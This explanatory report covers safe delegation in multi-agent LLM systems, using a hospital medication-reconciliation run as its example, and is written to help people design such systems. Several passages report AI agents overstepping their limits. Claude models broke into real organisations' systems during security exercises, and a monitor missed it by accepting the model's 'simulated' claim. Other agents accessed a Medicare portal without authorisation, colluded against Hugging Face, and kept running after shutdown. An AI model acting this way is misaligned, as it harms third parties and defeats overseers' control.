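Experiments with planted errors show what can happen, but they don't measure how often parents make mistakes. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, ran four multi-agent systems on standard benchmarks with GPT-4o as the parent and had people label the cause of each failure. The labellers attributed about 68% of failures to the parent's planning or routing and 32.4% to the executors, the agents that carried out the work. The parent's share was highest, at 79%, in a system that retrieved documents and combined what they contained.

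That split probably exaggerates the parent's fault. Zhu and colleagues note that parents often compensate for an executor's mistake by changing the plan, which puts more strain on the parent. If the new plan fails, the failure can look like the parent's own. GPT-4o is also an old model now. More worrying for a large batch, parents commonly lost track of how far the task had got, and then repeated work or stopped too soon.

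In other tests by Zhu and colleagues, the parent agent did no better with more reasoning. On a set of 679 synthetic tasks, GPT-5 got 25.1% of steps right with high reasoning effort, compared with 30.2% with low effort, and the low-effort setting used about 69% fewer tokens. They suggest that the model's own reasoning crowds out the reports from its executors.

### Why a second agent misses the first one's error

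A checker helps only to the extent that it makes mistakes on different lists from the agent it checks. If the errors are unrelated and the checker misses 10% of them, the hospital's 8 wrong lists fall to 0.8 on average. But if the brief contains a wrong rule and the checker works from the same brief as the sub-agents, it will apply that rule too and approve all 400 lists. Using a different model for the checker doesn't solve this, because the fault is in the brief.

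Two agents that run on the same model may share weaknesses even when their briefs differ. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, and that agents tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. They argue that these risks exist but do not measure them, so their report gives no value of *ρ* for a hospital to use.

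Some of the best evidence on deference comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that Claude models reached the internet during security exercises and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' prompts had described the exercises as closed off from the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated.

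Anthropic later tested whether a new AI monitor would have caught that case by reading the model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed it because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. But when separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown single tool outputs from the incident without the earlier context, they were much more likely to identify them as coming from a real system. Since the model was the same, the earlier context must have caused much of the mistake. A hospital's checker should therefore receive the paper chart and the proposed list, and form its own answer before it reads the sub-agent's explanation.

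Checking each sub-agent's output separately can also miss conflicts between outputs. Suppose a patient moved from Ward 3 to intensive care and appears in both wards' groups. Two sub-agents might each produce a list that matches the chart they read. Both lists would pass, and the patient's record would keep whichever one arrived last. Xie and colleagues mention a similar problem in travel booking, where parallel bookings conflicted after a flight was cancelled and nothing checked the overall state.

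### What structured handoffs and outside checks achieved

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, put 673 multiple-choice questions through three agents in sequence. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that proposal, and a critic gave the final answer. In the simple version, each agent passed on the question and a one-letter answer. In the structured version, software checked each output, passed it on in a fixed format, and recorded every stage so that Barrak could tell which agent had introduced or repaired an error.

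Barrak compared the two versions using eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in five. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 percentage points to a gain of 36.2. Most of the large gains were on programming questions, where the accuracy of three Claude agents rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. On logic questions, no combination gained more than 4 points.

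The programming results also show how much harm a checker can do. Gemini alone answered 99.2% of those questions correctly. When Gemini was the planner and executor and GPT-4o was the critic, accuracy in the simple version fell to 71.7%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o scored alone, so the critic must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. With structured handoffs, the same three agents reached 98.4%. Even the best structured combination improved little on Gemini alone, beating it by about one point on two sets of questions and not at all on the third.

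A low rate of harm can cancel the benefit of a check when most items are already right. Let *e* be the share of lists that are wrong before the check, *r* the share of wrong lists that the checker repairs, and *h* the share of correct lists that it spoils. The share that is wrong afterwards is:

*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

A checker that repairs 40% of wrong lists and spoils 1% of correct ones would, on average, repair 3.2 of the hospital's 8 wrong lists and spoil 3.9 correct ones, leaving slightly more errors than before. A checker that can only flag lists for a person avoids this, but the person then has to read the flags. Kim and colleagues found that teams with mutual review made about a fifth fewer factual errors, but on much harder tasks, where there were more mistakes to repair.

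Xie and colleagues tested a more thorough check, in which software placed between the agents split each message into single claims and compared them with claims it had already confirmed. Claims that matched went through. If a claim contradicted a confirmed one, the software returned the message to its sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. The remaining claims were new, and the operator could choose how many of them to verify against outside evidence.

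They tested this on three frameworks by planting false claims, some plain and some disguised. A run counted as a success if its result was usable and free of the false claim.

| Method | Successful runs | Tokens per successful run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checks, lightest setting | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checks, strictest setting | 93% | 57,610 |

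The improvement is large on average, but in the worst case the lightest setting kept the false claim out of only 58.3% of results. The verification step also used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a hospital would need an equally reliable source.

The defence needed the power to block messages. When Xie and colleagues kept the claim checks but removed blocking and rewriting, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The agents went on using claims that the software had already flagged as false. In the hospital, a warning attached to a list would help little if the next agent could still write that list to the record.

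Chen and colleagues found that a trusted source was just as important. In one test, the model recovered from 67% of the hidden faults when it had both the correct value from before the fault and permission to correct the error. With permission alone, it recovered from 8%, no better than in the ordinary runs. The test had only 24 pairs of runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital's paper charts are already a trusted source, as long as they are legible and complete.

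Asking a question before passing work on costs less. Lin and colleagues trained a small module to read each message between agents and ask for clarification when something seemed missing or unclear. It raised accuracy by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks and added less than 10% to time and cost. The gain is modest, but asking about an illegible dose would be worth the extra time if the nurse who wrote it is still on the ward to answer.

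### Lists that never come back

None of these checks can catch a missing patient. If a parent never hands out a patient's list, or a sub-agent leaves one out of its report, there is no wrong dose to find. The night manager may read a tidy summary of 399 patients and not notice that one is missing.

*Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis in primary care* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding headaches caused by another illness. Seven specialist agents each look for one warning sign. An orchestrator reads the case, lists the specialists it needs and calls them. With small models, the orchestrator sometimes did not call every agent it had listed. In one example, a patient had signs of both meningeal irritation and temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The orchestrator listed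 both specialists but called only the first.

Wu and colleagues added what they call a manual fan-out, although it is ordinary code and no person takes part. It compares the specialists listed with those that have answered and runs any that are missing. The system also keeps a record of pending and completed calls, and an error in one agent doesn't stop the others. The fan-out repairs calls that the orchestrator planned but failed to make. It can't be relied on when the orchestrator fails to list the right specialist. Running all seven specialists on every patient would close that gap but cost more.

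Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, to find out how often this had happened. It relied on AI agents to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access.

Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

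The agents could not have found the fourth incident, however carefully they read, because it wasn't in the 141,000 transcripts they searched. Checking the results against the search's own list would not have revealed the omission either. It was discovered only when Anthropic assembled the transcripts again for another purpose.

A hospital could make the same mistake when it chooses the 400 patients. If a program selects everyone whose record has a "charted on paper" flag, it will leave out a patient whose nurse forgot to set the flag. Chen and colleagues tested a program that sorted tasks by keywords and flags. It was wrong on all ten tasks where the flags were missing or misleading, while a language model that read the task descriptions got all ten right. It would be simpler for the hospital to start from the admissions register, which doesn't depend on what the staff did during the outage.

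The remedy for missing items is to check the items returned against the items sent, and to do the same at the steps before and after. Ordinary code can do this by comparing patient numbers.

| Comparison | What a difference can mean |
| --- | --- |
| Admissions register and lists sent | A patient never entered the batch |
| Lists sent and results returned | A sub-agent skipped a patient, or returned one that nobody had sent |
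| Results returned and changes in the record | A correction didn't save, or an agent made a change without reporting it |

The program should match patient numbers, not just totals, because 400 results could include one patient twice and leave another out. Every patient should have exactly one final status, such as corrected, no change needed, failed or needs a person. A list that needs no change should still produce a result. Otherwise it looks the same as a skipped list, and a script that drops empty results, like the one in Anthropic's documentation, would hide the difference.

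Matching counts show only that every list came back, so they would not reveal a wrong rule that had spoiled all 400. The hospital can catch more errors by also comparing the number of drugs in each list before and after the run. If a patient had 11 drugs before and has 10 afterwards, the sub-agent should name the missing drug and the chart entry showing that it was stopped.

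## How permissions pass from agent to sub-agent

A sub-agent with a flawless brief can still do harm if its login opens records it doesn't need, because the login determines what the record system will accept. If the hospital's 20 sub-agents all log in as the parent, each can open all 400 charts although it needs only 20. Together they have 8,000 agent-to-patient permissions for a job that requires 400.

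The usual remedy is to give each sub-agent fewer permissions than its parent, and only for a short time. This stops many unauthorised actions, but it doesn't stop a sub-agent from entering a wrong dose on a list it was supposed to correct, and it can fail to prevent harm that several agents cause together.

### What a sub-agent inherits

A sub-agent can inherit credentials, tools, data and the right to start agents of its own. The credential usually matters most. If a sub-agent's only tool is a form for looking up medication lists, but the form logs in with the parent's credential, the sub-agent can still look up every patient that the parent can. Data can spread just as widely, because a sub-agent forked to handle Ward 6 would also hold whatever staff had told the parent about the other wards. If a sub-agent can start further agents, each new one may inherit the same credential.

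*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes what it calls the transitive delegation problem, which can arise over several handoffs. The parent summarises a person's request, and a sub-agent receives part of the summary and calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person. The record system can confirm that the login is valid, but it can't link the resulting change to anything a person approved. In one of the paper's examples, an agent whose subtask is to summarise should not inherit permission to write.

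Sub-agents also tend to treat whatever the parent asks for as authorised. According to Reid and colleagues, this is because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever writes the prompt. For a sub-agent, the parent's brief takes the place of a user's instructions. A pharmacist told to cancel a blood thinner might ring the ward to ask who decided this, but a sub-agent may have only the brief to go on. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect in their experiments, where a phrase such as "verified by admin" made a false claim much more likely to spread.

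Limits on what an agent can do have to be enforced outside the model. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that a rule such as "always ask before deleting" gives little protection if it is only written in the prompt, because the model can ignore it. Software that checks each request before it reaches the records applies the rule whatever the model does.

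### Three failures of authority

Suppose the duty pharmacist approves a run to reconcile the medication lists of 400 named patients and save the corrections as drafts. Agents could exceed that approval in three ways, and each needs a different check.

A sub-agent that uses its parent's login can take actions that nobody approved. Suppose a pharmacist has approved only draft changes to medication lists, and a sub-agent finds that a ward stopped a patient's drug at 1 a.m. It corrects the list and also cancels the active order, because the parent's login allows both. No agent has misled another, and the sub-agent may be right about the drug, but it has cancelled an order without approval, and the nurse won't give the next dose. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, although OpenAI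 found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

A **confused deputy** is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of a party that lacks them. Suppose the sub-agent can only read lists, but the pharmacy runs a separate ordering agent that can cancel orders. The sub-agent sends it a request to cancel the 6 a.m. dose, and the ordering agent does so. The record system accepts the change because the ordering agent has the right to make it, and nothing checks whether the sub-agent had the right to request it. Reid and colleagues also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission spawns another agent to take the action for it.

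A sub-agent that nobody authorised could be a helper that another sub-agent started without the pharmacist's approval. Reid and colleagues instead use the term for sub-agents that keep running after their parent has stopped. At 2.30 a.m. the pharmacist discovers a wrong rule in the brief and shuts down the parent. If the shutdown doesn't reach the 20 sub-agents, they go on applying the rule, and no parent remains to collect their reports. The pharmacist may believe the run is over while corrections are still arriving. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass a shutdown on to the agents it started, that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails, and that the number of agents running be capped.

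### The narrowing rule

The common principle is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions that its own task needs. For a sub-agent, the rule has an upper bound as well:

*P*<sub>child</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>parent</sub> ∩ *N*<sub>task</sub>

A sub-agent must have only permissions that its parent agent holds and that its task needs. These permissions should expire no later than the parent's, and the sub-agent should have no right to delegate further unless the grant explicitly includes one.

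A sub-agent's permissions need to be limited both to what its task needs and to what its parent is permitted to do. Suppose the parent can read 400 lists and save drafts, and the Ward 6 sub-agent needs 20 of those lists, the power to save drafts, and a dose sheet in a system that the parent can't open. Without the limit to the task's needs, the sub-agent would also get the other 380 lists. Without the limit to the parent's permissions, it would get the dose sheet, and the parent could use the sub-agent to get data that the parent can't open itself. With both limits, the sub-agent gets only its 20 lists and the power to save drafts. This can leave the job unfinished, so the sub-agent must report that it couldn't open the dose sheet, and a person can decide whether to grant access.

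The same rule should apply to the first handoff, from a person to the parent agent. Here the duty pharmacist approves the run, because a night manager who has no right to change a medication list cannot pass that right to an agent.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the rule to five properties of a grant: its purpose, the labels on the data it covers, the operations it allows, the places where output may go, and the number of further handoffs. When one agent delegates to another, the first four may not expand and the number of handoffs must fall, so a grant with two handoffs left can produce a chain of at most two. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts starts another to format the summary. The formatting agent can transform text and return it to the user, but it can't read the contracts. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination,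 the software refuses the grant before the second agent receives any work.

Muruaga's version also passes down prohibitions. A child agent can use only the resources, action types and classes of data that both its parent's scope and its own role allow. It is also bound by every forbidden combination listed in either the scope or the role. If the hospital bars the parent from combining reading psychiatric notes with sending outside messages in the same run, every agent below it inherits the ban and none can remove it.

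*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reports that some systems choose permissions by comparing their descriptions with the description of the task. That choice may depend on a model, which could easily include the right to change orders because the brief mentions orders. If the parent has that right, taking the overlap between its permissions and those chosen for the task won't remove it. The hospital doesn't need a model for this step, since the program that assigns the patients already has their record numbers and every sub-agent does the same job.

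Permissions can also depend on circumstances. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes unconstrained delegation from delegation that applies only while certain conditions hold. The hospital could let the Ward 3 sub-agent open a chart only while the patient is on Ward 3. If the patient moves to intensive care during the run, the Ward 3 sub-agent loses access, which reduces the chance that two sub-agents will save conflicting lists. The paper also argues that limiting the resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do. For example, the hospital can list 20 patients more easily than it can list every mistake an agent might make with their charts.

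An agent that has a permission need not be allowed to pass it on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests separate rules for which permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent can be good at a task without being able to judge whether another agent is trustworthy. In those cases, an outside verifier could approve the transfer. With 20 identical sub-agents, the hospital can judge their trustworthiness once, before the night of the outage.

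*AgentCap* (2026) shows how software could enforce the rule. Each agent that delegates signs the new grant. Whenever a sub-agent makes a request, the software traces that sub-agent's grant back to the first one. At every handoff it checks the signature, whether the permissions narrowed, and whether anyone has withdrawn the grant, even if the chain passed an earlier check. The operator also specifies which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many levels deep. The hospital could let the parent delegate to list-checking agents but prevent those agents from delegating further.

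### A sample grant

The following grant would suit one sub-agent in the hospital's run. The record system should refuse anything that the grant doesn't list.

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| On behalf of | The duty pharmacist, by name |
| Approved task | Reconcile medication lists after the outage |
| Issued to | Sub-agent 7, this instance only |
| Delegated by | The parent agent, with its own grant number |
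| Patients | 20 record numbers, written out in full |
| May read | Medication lists, current orders, and paper charts scanned after the outage |
| May write | Drafts in the pharmacists' review queue |
| May send results to | The parent agent |
| Valid | 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. |
| Further delegation | None |

The line that limits writing to drafts is probably the most protective. A draft (or staged write) is a proposed change that the system keeps separate from the live record until someone approves it. Drafts also make retries safer. If a sub-agent stalls and its replacement adds the same missed dose again, this creates a duplicate draft but doesn't change the live list.

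At three minutes a list, 20 lists take the full 60 minutes before the grant expires, so one illegible chart could leave the last list unfinished. The program should then mark that list as failed and request a new grant for that patient. Extending every grant to the end of the shift would be simpler, but it would also let a runaway sub-agent keep its access for several more hours. If the hospital runs one agent per list, as the accuracy evidence favours, it could issue 400 grants that each cover one patient and last perhaps ten minutes.

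If the sub-agent tries to cancel an order under this grant, the request is refused. It also can't obtain credentials for a helper, because the grant allows no further delegation. If the sub-agent keeps running after the parent stops, it loses access by 3 a.m. It could still save unwanted drafts until then, so the hospital also needs a way to withdraw grants immediately.

The grant doesn't fully solve the confused deputy problem. Sub-agent 7 can't contact the ordering agent directly, but the parent might pass along its request to cancel an order. The ordering agent would then use its own credential, which allows cancellations. To prevent this, the request has to carry sub-agent 7's permissions, and the record system has to allow only what both agents may do. The system would then reject the cancellation, because sub-agent 7 has no right to cancel orders.

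Permission to contact an agent is also different from permission to make a particular request of it. SAGA, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, decides the two separately. Reid and colleagues recommend checking permissions again at each privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. A check made only at the start of the run would miss the pharmacist withdrawing a permission halfway through.

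### Tokens that record who acts for whom

A hospital can build part of this with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program get limited access to a service without the user's password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, specifies how a program can trade one token for another that suits a different service or actor.

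For the hospital's run, the exchange would work like this:

1. The parent sends the authorization server, which issues tokens, a token for the duty pharmacist and a token for sub-agent 7. It also names the access it wants and the system where the sub-agent will use it.
2. The server validates both tokens and applies the hospital's policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the server issues a new token that names the pharmacist as the person represented and sub-agent 7 as the actor.
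4. Sub-agent 7 presents the new token to the record system.

A simplified version of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "duty-pharmacist",
  "scope": "charts.read drafts.write",
  "exp": "03:00",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent-07",
    "act": { "sub": "parent-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" field, short for subject, identifies the person. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and the "act" field inside it identifies the previous agent. A longer chain would add more layers, with the earliest actor innermost. A separate field, "may_act", can list in advance who may act for the person, so the server can refuse any other agent.

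The standard distinguishes this kind of delegation from impersonation. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the pharmacist, so the record system can't distinguish the sub-agent's request from the pharmacist's own. That may be acceptable for a single trusted program, but with 20 sub-agents the log would fill with changes under the pharmacist's name, many at the same moment, and nobody could tell from those entries which agent had made which change. The standard allows both, so the hospital has to configure its server to name the agent.

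Recording the chain doesn't narrow anyone's access. Muruaga points out that token exchange leaves it to whoever runs the token server to reduce access at each handoff. The standard also requires systems to decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are kept only as a history. A record system that follows the standard therefore can't refuse sub-agent 7 on the ground that the parent lacked a permission, so the server has to remove that permission when it issues the token.

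A request that names several kinds of access and several systems covers every kind at every system. If the parent requests reading and draft-writing at both the record system and the pharmacy system, it is requesting four permissions when the job may need only two. Separate tokens would be narrower. The "scope" field is a list of words, so the hospital would have to store the 20 patient numbers elsewhere, perhaps in a policy that the record system looks up for each token.

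A more serious gap is that cancelling an agent's token may not cancel the tokens of its sub-agents, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the pharmacist cancels the parent's token at 2.10 a.m., the sub-agents' tokens may remain valid until 3 a.m. unless the hospital's software passes the cancellation on. *AgentCap* avoids this by checking, each time an agent makes a request, whether permission has been withdrawn at any handoff. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes automatically cancelling permissions along the whole chain when monitoring detects suspicious behaviour.

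Cancelling everything below the parent could interrupt unrelated work if the run shares an agent with other departments. VERA, another system in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent chain of authority to it remains valid. An agent that looks up drug interactions for both the overnight run and the emergency department could keep serving the emergency department after the run ends.

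### Newer proposals and what is in use

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that published token exchange, would fill some of these gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the chain of actors across successive exchanges, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. For example, a hospital might want an outside pharmacy to know which agent is making a request without seeing every agent that handled it earlier. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way for organisations to record an agent that acts for a person. Neither draft is a standard. The first is due to expire on 17 December 2026 and the second on 1 November 2026.

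Other proposals would let an agent narrow its own token without contacting a server. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the holder add restrictions but not remove them. The parent could restrict a token for 400 patients to 20 and hand it to a sub-agent. This would be useful if the authorization server were still down after the outage. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) presents token exchange as the standard option for centrally managed systems, such as those in most hospitals. The Agent Identity Protocol combines the agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and a record of their origin in one chain of tokens, and ties the authority to particular calls.

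The published evidence of use is thin.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token exchange | Names the person and the acting agent | Published specification since January 2020 |
| The drafts by Prasad and colleagues and McGuinness | A consistent or checkable record of the actors | Proposals |
| Macaroons and Biscuits | Narrowing without a central server | No native support from major identity providers in March 2026 |
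| *AgentCap*, *DelegateGuard* and Muruaga's design | Narrowing that software enforces at each handoff | Research designs |

The entry on Macaroons and Biscuits comes from Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but here acknowledges a gap in what such companies offer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that the newer proposals agree on preserving the chain and narrowing access at each step, but treats this as an idea shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

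The product a hospital buys may also not implement the published specification. Before relying on the product, the hospital could start one sub-agent in a test system and inspect the token that reaches the records system. If the token names only a shared service account, the hospital doesn't yet have delegation as the standard defines it.

### Tracing a change back to a person

Suppose a pharmacist approves a draft at 4 a.m., and a doctor notices at rounds that it removed a patient's epilepsy drug. The hospital needs to find out which agent proposed the change, what that agent had read, and who had authorised the work. The patient's record won't contain all of this, so the log has to connect the change to each earlier step.

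| Question | Log entry that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| What changed? | Patient, drug, old and new values, time, and who approved the draft |
| Which agent proposed it? | The ID of that sub-agent instance, with its model and version |
| What did the agent have to go on? | The full brief and the chart entries that it opened |
| Which permission did it use? | The grant number and the record system's decision |
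| Where did the permission come from? | The parent's ID and grant number, and those of any earlier agent |
| Who authorised the run? | The person's name and the exact task that they approved |

The ID has to identify one running copy of an agent. Reid and colleagues warn that an ID for a type of agent, or for its underlying model, can't separate the actions of otherwise identical sub-agents. If the log contains only "medication agent", the hospital can't tell whether one sub-agent misread one chart or all 20 applied a wrong rule. It would have to check all 400 lists to find out.

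Tracing an action to an agent may not identify the person responsible. Reid and colleagues give three causes: several people share one service account, an agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the identity system doesn't link agents to their owners. They recommend that every agent ID link to a named owner who oversees the agent's configuration and behaviour. In the hospital, that owner might be the head of pharmacy informatics, while the duty pharmacist authorised the night's run. The log should name both people, because a badly configured agent and a badly chosen task need different corrections.

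The log should also include refused requests. If the record system blocked 18 of the 20 sub-agents from cancelling orders, the brief probably told them to cancel. Reid and colleagues also suggest recording how each agent interpreted what it received. An entry showing that a sub-agent took "not charted" to mean "stopped" would lead an investigator directly to the faulty rule. Investigators should treat these entries with some caution, because a model's account of its reasoning doesn't always match what determined its output.

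The agents should not be able to edit the log. Muruaga's design stores it out of their reach, allows additions but no changes, and blocks any action that it can't record. Blocking unrecorded actions has a drawback in a hospital recovering from an outage, because a fault in the logging system would stop the whole run. But if the run only produces drafts, waiting for a repair is safer than continuing without a record. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which may be too soon for an investigation, apart from any retention period set by health-care law.

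Investigators may be unable to trace harm to a single mistake, even with a complete log. Reid and colleagues describe harm that emerges from many actions, each reasonable on its own and none decisive. They recommend assigning responsibility for the system before it runs, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one agent at fault.

### Harm that narrow permissions allow

Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions limits which records it can reach, but doesn't settle, in Muruaga's words, "whether a single authorized action is the right one". A sub-agent with permission to draft changes for 20 patients can draft 20 wrong changes. Narrowing also doesn't stop a wrong rule in the parent's brief from spreading, because every sub-agent can apply the rule without exceeding its own permissions.

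To measure the controls separately from the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted a harmful tool call into each run after the agent's first legitimate one. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four settings. The controls were less effective against other kinds of harm, even with an extra check that compared each action with a task description fixed in advance. That check cut the rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the rate of actions that Muruaga classed as manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

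Data theft is easier to block than manipulated entries because it usually requires an unusual combination of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending something outside, which software can forbid. A manipulated entry may use the same action as a correct one. In the hospital, changing 5 mg to 50 mg and changing 50 mg to 5 mg both require permission to draft a dose change. The controls also reduced agents' performance on their legitimate work, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other, in tests on 949 pairs of tasks and harmful instructions. One researcher ran these tests on their own design, so independent results could differ.

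Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Suppose one sub-agent can read medication lists but can't send messages, and another can message outside pharmacies but can't read the lists. The first includes a patient's drugs in its report, the parent copies them into the second one's brief, and the second sends them to a pharmacy that has no reason to receive them. Both sub-agents stayed within their permissions, but no agent was allowed to both read the lists and send their contents outside.

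Muruaga's design addresses such cases by keeping a history of the session and refusing any action that would complete a forbidden combination. The hospital would have to list the combinations in advance, and the guarantee covers only those on the list. All 20 sub-agents would also need to share one history. If each had its own, the software would check one agent's reading and another's sending separately, and allow both. Checks would have to run one at a time, because two requests checked at the same time could both pass before either appeared in the history. The checks should be fast enough, since 99% took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle machine.

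The same problem affects limits on total harm. Muruaga gives each resource a score for the damage an agent could do with it, and gives each chain of agents a ceiling. A child starts with everything its parent has used already counted against the ceiling, and can use only resources whose scores fit within what remains, so its reach can't exceed its parent's. But this limit applies to each child separately. If 20 sub-agents could each use whatever the parent had left, together they could use 20 times that amount, so they need to draw on one shared total.

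Agents that exceed their own permissions can also combine their efforts. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security evaluations communicated without permission and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were running in parallel and were supposed to be isolated from one another. They were not sub-agents on a business task.

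## Limits on the size, speed and effects of a run

Narrow permissions limit which records an agent can reach, but not how many agents run, how fast they work, or how many wrong changes they make before someone stops them. A hospital can cap the number of agents and their spending, try the job on a few lists first, and hold changes as drafts. It can also attach a unique key to each request so that a retry doesn't repeat a change. In a large simulated test, request keys cut duplicate actions from 28% to 4%. There is less evidence for most of the other limits, and some are supported only by arithmetic.

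### Caps on agents and spending

If every agent starts *b* more, a run of depth *d* contains this many sub-agents:

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>*d*</sup> = *b*(*b*<sup>*d*</sup> − 1) / (*b* − 1)

If each agent spawns five sub-agents, a run has 5 sub-agents in total at depth 1, 30 at depth 2, 155 at depth 3 and 780 at depth 4. Each extra level makes the run about five times as large.

Some current models delegate often. In the *APEX-Accounting* benchmark (2026), Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B started them in 12–13%. The average is a total per task, so it doesn't show whether sub-agents started sub-agents of their own. Heavy delegation was not associated with larger performance gains, which suggests that a cap on sub-agents may reduce accuracy only slightly.

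Each kind of cap leaves a gap that another has to cover.

| Cap | What it limits | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | Growth from sub-agents that start sub-agents | One parent starting thousands |
| Agents running at once | Speed, and load on the record system | A run of any size: 780 sub-agents finish in 39 rounds of 20 |
| Tokens or money | Total work by the models | Many wrong changes, because each costs few tokens |
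| Tool calls | Number of actions | One call that changes many records |

*LCM* (2026) describes a system with no depth cap. Any sub-agent that delegates must declare which part of its task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. This rule is meant to prevent an endless chain in which each agent hands its entire task to the next and none does any work. No runaway delegation occurred in the paper's evaluation. If software also checked that every sub-agent kept at least one list and that no two held the same list, the hospital's run could never exceed 400 sub-agents. Without that check, the limit depends on the models' own declarations, so it is still worth adding a depth cap, which takes little effort.

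As with permissions, software outside the agents has to enforce the caps, since a model may not follow its instructions. A single agent also lacks the information to apply a limit to the whole run. If 20 sub-agents make 50 changes each, no sub-agent's context shows the total of 1,000, but software that every request passes through can count the changes.

For tokens and money, the software can apply one rule at every handoff:

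*c*<sub>parent</sub> + Σ*B*<sub>child</sub> ≤ *B*<sub>parent</sub>

Here *c* is what the parent itself spends and *B* is a budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every agent in the tree obeys the rule, the whole tree stays within the top agent's budget. It counts retries against that budget too. If the hospital's parent has 2 million tokens, it could keep 200,000 for itself, give each of the 20 sub-agents 80,000, and reserve the last 200,000 for replacements.

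If a sub-agent acts and then crashes before reporting, software that refunds its whole allowance would let a replacement spend the same money twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a method that keeps actions with unknown outcomes charged to the budget until there is proof of what happened. Total spending stayed within budget in all the crashes, retries, duplicates and late completions that the paper evaluated. However, some of the allowance may remain unavailable as the deadline approaches.

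Other designs directly control the right to start agents. *L3M* (2026) makes it a separate permission with three levels. An agent may be barred from starting others, allowed to start only sub-agents that end when the call that created them returns, or allowed to start sub-agents that persist. Retiring an agent also retires everything below it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, has a configurable depth limit of five and requires a person to sign for each new sub-agent.

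Besides the ceiling on possible damage, Muruaga's design sets five other limits at the start of a session. They cover delegation depth, compute cost, irreversible effects, data sensitivity and the mixing of domains. Muruaga tested the design in 99 delegation scenarios at depths of two to eight. Such tests can show that software enforces a limit, but not how much harm the limit would prevent in a hospital. Reid and colleagues propose platform-wide caps on call rates and resource use in addition to their cap on the number of agents, but report no measured effect for any of these.

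### Fewer agents with the right to act

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, distinguishes delegating work from delegating the right to act. An agent that only reads patients' charts and suggests changes uses computing power but can't give a patient the wrong drug. Wang would let such agents multiply but ration the right to take irreversible actions.

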